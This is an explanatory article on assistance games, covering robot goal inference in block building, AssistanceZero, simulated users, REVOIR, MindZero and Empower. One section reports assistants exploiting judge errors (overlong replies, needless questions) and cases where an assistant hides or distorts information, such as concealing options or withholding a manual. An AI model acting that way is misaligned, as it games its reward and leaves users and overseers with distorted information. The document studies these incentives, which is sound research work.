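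A human and a robot take turns placing blocks, four in total. The human wants one of two shapes, and the robot doesn't know which. After the first two moves, one block stands on top of another. The wide shape needs two more blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The human places the third block, and the robot places the fourth.

The robot assumes that the human chooses as if building alone. Someone who wants the wide shape has to put the third block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape is equally happy with the side or the top, so the robot expects each half the time. If the robot's initial belief in the wide shape is b, a block at the side raises it to

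b / (b + ½ × (1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

With b at 0.2, the new belief is only one third. The robot still considers the tall shape more likely, so it completes that shape by putting the last block on top. If the human puts the third block on top instead, the robot puts the last one at the side, which also completes the tall shape. The robot completes the tall shape in both cases whenever b is below one third. Assuming a more rational human doesn't help, because the formula is already for a human who never makes a mistake.

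Lazarski and Fisac prove a general version. Suppose k actions are optimal for the goal the human has, m actions are optimal for the other goal, and the k actions are all among the m. One of the shared actions can then raise the robot's belief in the true goal no higher than

m × b / (m × b + k × (1 − b))

The limit is less severe if the other goal allows many alternatives. With k = 1 and m = 12, the robot comes to favour the true goal if b was above 1/13, or about 8%. House building often offers many equally good next blocks, so a human's choice of one particular block can be strong evidence even if they aren't trying to teach.

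### Expecting the human to teach

The remedy that Lazarski and Fisac propose is a robot that expects the human to choose informative actions. They construct it in steps. They start with the robot above, but let it make occasional mistakes. They then work out which third block a human should choose when playing with that robot. With b at 0.2 and a fairly noisy robot, the expected rewards are:

| Shape the human wants | Third block at the side | Third block on top |
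|---|---|---|
| Wide | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall | 1.32 | 1.76 |

The human should now choose the side for the wide shape and the top for the tall one. The improved robot expects the human to reason this way, so it treats a block at the side as proof that the human wants the wide shape, whatever it believed before. Without the noise that causes its mistakes, the first robot would build the tall shape in every case, and the human would have no reason to prefer either action.

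Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible pair of policies, but only under narrow conditions. Each goal needs signalling actions that no other goal shares, and sending the signal must not reduce the pair's reward. The human must also always pick the action with the highest value. If the human in the table instead chose the side 71% of the time for the wide shape and 39% of the time for the tall one, a block at the side would raise the robot's belief in the wide shape only from 20% to 31%.

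The building game can't meet the first condition, which requires each goal to have at least one action of its own, because the game has about 10⁴⁰⁰ goals and only 12,107 actions. People could still reveal a house gradually through many informative actions, but Lazarski and Fisac leave to future work both signals that fit several goals and methods that take more than one step.

The remedy also has a cost if people don't teach. Suppose that 20% of people want the wide shape, which matches the robot's initial belief. The following percentages, which the example implies but the paper doesn't report, show how often each robot would complete the right shape:

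| | Human acts as if alone | Human teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Robot expects a human who acts as if alone | 80% | 80% |
| Robot expects a human who teaches | 60% | 100% |

The robot that expects teaching fails with people who want the tall shape and happen to start at the side. It does better overall only if more than half of people teach. This is an instance of the ranking that Milli and Dragan proved for all games with a shared reward. In the recordings they analysed, a teaching model better described 70% of the people who knew a learner would study their moves, but only about 10% of those who didn't.

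Lazarski and Fisac reply that a robot expecting to be taught responds more strongly to human cues, which gives people more control even if the robot's model of them is inaccurate. The table supports both positions. The robot that expects a solitary human is right more often when people don't teach, but the 20% who want the wide shape can never get it. With the robot that expects teaching, anyone who knows how it interprets their actions can get either shape.

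### When the human can break blocks

The two-shape example allows only placements and ends with the robot's fourth block. In the building game, a human who wanted the wide shape could break the block the robot had just put on top.

Breaking a block avoids the limit because it is a good action only if the block is wrong. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of one third to the wide shape when it places the top block. A human who wants the wide shape then breaks that block with probability 50%, and one who wants the tall shape breaks it by mistake with probability 1%. If the block is broken, the odds for the wide shape go from 1:2 to 25:1, or about 96%. The robot can infer this without expecting the human to teach it. The wall clip shows a similar recovery. The human could not keep the assistant from building too high but needed to break only one block to change what it did next.

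Lazarski and Fisac's result therefore shows that a person may be unable to prevent a mistake and have to correct it afterwards. It does not show that people can't steer AssistanceZero, even though AssistanceZero trained with a human model that plans alone. Correcting a mistake here usually takes a few actions, and the shared reward largely makes up for them.

Correction could still fail if the assistant is too sure of itself. Suppose it gives the right design a probability of 1 in 10,000, perhaps because nothing like it appeared among the training houses. With the same probabilities as before, breaking one block would raise that probability to only 0.5%. A second break would raise it to 20% and a third to 93%, but the assistant might put the block back after each break in the meantime. Laidlaw and colleagues tested on houses from the same collection as the training houses, so their results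 provide little evidence about how the assistant responds to corrections on an unusual building.

Correction would also fail if blocks were permanent. The assistant should then wait for stronger evidence before acting, as the earlier calculation shows, but waiting helps only if the human can provide that evidence. In the two-shape example, a human who acts as if alone cannot provide it before the last block is placed.

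## From block building to language assistants

Laidlaw and colleagues end their paper by proposing to train language models through assistance games instead of RLHF. They did not build such a game, but later work has tried several of its parts.

In the proposed game, the actions are chat messages. The human and the assistant take turns until the human ends the conversation, and the state is everything they have written so far. The goal is a written description of a task, which only the human sees. A language model plays the human, prompted to act like a person with that task and perhaps trained further on real chats. At the end, another language model reads the description and judges whether the assistant completed the task. For a programming assistant, the goal could instead be a set of tests that the code must pass, some of them hidden even from the human.

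Laidlaw and colleagues expect an assistant trained this way to ask clarifying questions, especially if the tasks are too complex to describe in one or two messages. If the human's first message contained the whole task, the assistant would have nothing to ask.

### What carries over

The assistance POMDP carries over unchanged, since the assistant still looks for the best response to a fixed human model. Much of the rest of AssistanceZero relies on features of the block world:

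| | Building game | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A block type at each of 1,100 locations | A text with no fixed parts |
| Reward | +1 or −1 per block, calculated exactly | One judgement at the end |
| Next state | Follows from the block rules | Adds the new message, but is harder to predict if the assistant also uses software or the web |
| Human's next action | One of a fixed list of over 20,000 | Any message |

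The loss of the grid matters most, because the goal head relies on separate probabilities for each location and a task description has no locations. A planner could instead write out a few complete guesses about the task and have a judge score a reply under each. These guesses would resemble POMCP's particles, with a language model generating the plausible candidates.

The human action head is easier to replace, because language models can already predict a user's next message. But tree search over messages takes a lot of computation. If an assistant's message has 300 tokens (words or parts of words) and the user's reply has 50, simulating one exchange takes about 350 passes through a large network, so 100 simulations would take at least 35,000 passes to choose a single message. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues,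 2026) states that existing solvers for assistance games, including AssistanceZero, cannot handle goals and interactions in natural language.

A single judgement at the end also gives little information about which messages helped. But conversations are short, and a language model can already hold one before this training starts. PPO failed in the building game partly because its early actions were almost random, so reinforcement learning without search may work better in chat.

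### Practising with simulated users

Suh and colleagues came close to testing the proposal. They gave a simulated user a short description of what a real user had wanted from a chatbot. They hid this description from the assistant but showed it to two language models, which scored each conversation of up to five exchanges. They trained the assistant using reinforcement learning without search.

They compared simulated users built from the same language model. Some were only prompted to act like a person, while another was fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to ChatGPT. In a study with 283 participants, each person worked on a writing task with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at every turn. The table compares the simplest prompted user with the fine-tuned one:

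| | Starting assistant | Trained with prompted user | Trained with fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' score with the prompted user (0–100) | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Judges' score with the fine-tuned user (0–100) | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| How often people preferred it to the starting assistant | – | 50.6% ± 4.2 | 58.1% ± 3.8 |

Training with the prompted user raised the judges' score by 20 points when the assistant talked to that same user, but people could hardly tell the difference. A high score in a simulated conversation is therefore weak evidence that an assistant helps people. Similarly, in the building game, the human models made without human data were the worst training partners.

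Larger models did not solve the problem. On a benchmark of real requests, assistants trained with users simulated by prompted models did about equally well whether those models had 14 or 32 billion parameters. When the simulated users were fine-tuned, the share of requirements the assistant met rose from 60.7% with a 7-billion-parameter model to 64.8% with a 32-billion-parameter one. Laidlaw and colleagues mention fine-tuning the simulated human as an option, but these results suggest it is important.

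The better assistant won only 58% of comparisons. The participants worked only on writing tasks, chosen from a list. The assistant was a small model with 3 billion parameters. In the benchmark's maths and coding categories, the choice between the two simulated users made no significant difference.

### Does the game remove the reason to deceive?

Laidlaw and colleagues write in their introduction that assistance games "remove incentives for deception". In their proposal for language models, they promise only "less incentive for deception", which is easier to defend.

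Under RLHF, an annotator who overlooks a bug may reward the code that contains it. In the proposed game, the assistant would gain nothing by hiding the bug from the user if the judge or a hidden test still caught it. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how sharing a reward can make it worthwhile to reveal a failure. An assistant installs software on a remote machine, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which gives them both a shared reward of 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. Without an error log, running the experiment has an expected reward of −0.5, so the human doesn't run it and the reward is 0. If the assistant turns on the log, the human runs the experiment only after a successful installation, and the average reward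 is 0.5.

However, the judge is only a proxy for the user's goal. The building game calculates its reward exactly from the blueprint, but a language model that judges a conversation can make mistakes, and training can teach an assistant to exploit them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found this for mathematical answers in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* An assistant that fools both the user and the judge receives the full reward. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained against a small judge learned to write overlong replies and ask unnecessary clarifying questions, though these tricks were less effective against a stronger judge. Since training can produce unnecessary questions, asking more of them is not enough to show that the proposal works. Hidden tests are harder to exploit, but they catch only the bugs they cover.

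It also matters whose judgement supplies the reward. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulated users that rate each reply from 1 to 5. Using these ratings as the reward worked as well as training with a separate judge and took less than half the computation. But the ratings are designed to reflect only what a user could notice. They may represent users' opinions well, but would bring back the incentive to hide mistakes that users can't see.

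Emmons and colleagues found that an assistant may have reason to withhold or distort information even if its reward is exactly right. They study games in which neither player sees everything, and give three reasons:

- **The assistant knows something it cannot say.** A human sees a list of ten software versions but doesn't know which are compatible with the rest of the system. The assistant knows, but can't send messages, so it hides the incompatible versions.
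- **The assistant wants to learn a preference.** A human is choosing between two similar computers. The assistant makes one look like a different type, because the choice will then reveal which type the human prefers for later jobs.
- **The human makes mistakes.** One of two commands is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual gives the exact values, while a summary says only which command is better. The human is more likely to choose the wrong command when the difference in expected value is small. With one common model of such mistakes, the average reward is 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so the assistant should withhold the manual.

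The players in the building game see the whole site, so the assistant has no information to hide. But a language assistant may have read thousands of files that its user has not. In an experiment by Emmons and colleagues, an assistant with more private information had a stronger incentive to interfere.

Emmons and colleagues proved that the first two reasons disappear if the players can communicate freely in both directions. Chat lets players communicate in both directions, but messages take time to read, and people can misunderstand them. Communication doesn't remove the third reason, because neither player has private information in that case.

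They call this behaviour interference rather than deception, because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. Someone who knows that the assistant hides incompatible versions learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. Most users of a language model don't know its policy, so they could easily take a false choice between two computers at face value.

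### When a question is worth asking

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues apply the theory of assistance games without training a new model. Their method, REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning), decides whether a language assistant should ask a question or act:

1. A language model proposes several guesses about what the user wants, and weights each by how well it fits the conversation.
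2. The program drafts possible replies and scores each one under every guess. The best weighted average is the value of acting now.
3. It drafts possible questions, simulates the user's answers, updates the weights, and estimates how good the next reply would be.
4. It asks a question only if the improvement is worth more than the cost of asking.

Suppose a request has two possible meanings, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and a reply is worth 1 if it fits the right one. Replying immediately is worth 0.6. If asking a question reveals the right meaning but subtracts 0.1, asking is worth 0.9. But if the user can correct a wrong reply and this subtracts 0.15, replying first is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.94, so the assistant shouldn't ask. As in the building game, acting early is more worthwhile when mistakes are easy to fix.

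A method that asks questions only to reduce its uncertainty ignores this difference. On a set of ambiguous questions, a version of REVOIR that valued information for its own sake was about as accurate when its reply ended the conversation. But with one of the language models tested, the competing methods that asked questions to reduce uncertainty needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions, depending on the method and setting.

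Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks in which the user has hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 58.8% of preferences for users included as examples in its prompt and 56.0% for new users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. The best version of REVOIR kept separate beliefs about different parts of the user's preferences, much as the goal head does for different locations.

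All these users were simulated, and language models also scored the answers to the ambiguous questions. People who checked a sample of 57 scores agreed with 41 of them. REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question that becomes useful only after a second one.

### Learning goals from actions alone

AssistanceZero trains its goal head on the blueprints of the practice houses, but recordings of real people rarely come with a correct description of what they wanted. Zhang and colleagues avoid the need for one in MindZero. Their language model watches someone act and lists several possible goals m with probabilities q. Its reward is

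Σ q(m) × [log P(actions | m) + log P(m)] − Σ q(m) × log q(m)

where P(m) is the probability of the goal before any actions. A planner or another language model estimates how likely the actions are under each goal. Suppose two goals are equally likely at first, and the observed actions have a probability of 0.08 under one and 0.02 under the other. The reward is highest when the model gives the goals 80% and 20%, which is also the answer from Bayes' rule. Without the last term, which rewards keeping several possibilities open, the model would do best by giving the first goal 100%.

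In simulated household tasks, MindZero's best version helped a simulated person finish 19.1% faster, compared with 5.2% without this term and 10.3% when the model could output only one goal. In the block-moving task, the speedup was 23.0% or 24.5%, depending on the size of the model. Two much larger models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash, gave no speedup there because their guesses changed so often that the helper kept turning around.

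Twelve people then did the household tasks. They were 19.7% faster with MindZero and 23.4% faster with Gemini-3-Flash. The difference between the two was not significant, but the standard errors were above 6 points, so a considerable gap could have gone undetected. MindZero's results show that a model can learn to infer goals without being given the correct answers. MindZero still needs a good estimate of how people act given a particular goal, a weakness it shares with any assistant trained with a simulated human.

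### When both players learn

Real users adapt to an assistant, and some assistants keep learning from their users. Gensyn says its public Minecraft demonstration, BlockAssist, trains an updated assistant on a recording of each completed game.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how well two learning players can do in a simpler game. In each round, the human sees the current goal and takes one action. The assistant sees only that action and responds, and both receive the same reward. Each player uses a learning algorithm, and the paper compares their total reward with that of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight.

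They proved that the players can earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of that total, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds. The shortfall per round therefore halves each time T increases sixteenfold. If the players agree beforehand how to translate sequences of human actions into assistant policies, the total shortfall grows only as √T, so the shortfall per round halves each time T quadruples.

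They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a fraction above 1 − 1/e in every such game, unless RP and NP are the same, and computer scientists believe these two classes of problems are different. This is a worst-case limit, so an assistant may do better in games with more structure.

The result does not yet provide a practical way to train language assistants. The computing time grows with the number of possible goals, so the method can't handle 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses or every task someone could describe. The guarantee also requires the human to follow a particular learning algorithm, which real people won't do.

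### Helping without guessing the goal

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, by Evan Ellis, Vivek Myers and colleagues, describes a coding assistant that aims to increase the programmer's empowerment, meaning how much the programmer's next actions influence what happens later. The assistant doesn't try to infer what the programmer wants. Typing a predictable line has little influence, so the assistant should write that line and stop when the programmer has a real choice to make.

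The training method, called Empower, needs only existing programs. It cuts a program at a random point and finds the longest continuation for which

−log₂ P(continuation | program so far) < η

where P comes from a language model and η is a threshold. The assistant then learns to write exactly that continuation. In the simulated tests η was 0.32, which requires a total probability above about 80%. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.97, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.3, the first three together have a probability of 88%, but adding the fourth lowers it to 27%. The assistant therefore learns to write three tokens and stop.

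In tests with a language model as the programmer, assistants trained with Empower increased the success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192% over an SFT baseline, almost tripling it.

In the study with 18 people, 14 preferred the Empower assistant to its rival (p = 0.015, which matches a one-sided test). Participants accepted 8.08% of Empower's suggestions, compared with 6.18% of the rival's, and later deleted less of the accepted text. The rival was an untrained model limited to 20 tokens per suggestion, not the SFT baseline. The study also used a threshold of 4, which allows much less certain continuations than the simulated tests did. The 192% gain is therefore weak evidence of how much this version helped people.

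Participants may have liked the Empower assistant mainly because it interrupted them less. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the other assistant. At the reported acceptance rates, people accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the other assistant. It is also unclear whether Empower would help with ordinary software, because all the experiments used competitive programming problems.

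Empower resembles the building game's pretrained assistant, which barely helped. Predicting the next step is more useful in a code editor, where accepting a suggestion saves the programmer from typing it.

Ellis and colleagues describe empowerment as a special case of assistance games, in which the human's ability to influence the future is used in place of the unknown reward. This keeps the assistant from working confidently towards the wrong goal, and training requires neither a simulated user nor a judge. But it limits how much the assistant can do. If a program could sort a list in ascending or descending order, Empower would leave the choice to the programmer. An assistant that inferred the goal might recognise the right order from earlier code, or ask the programmer, and then finish the whole function.
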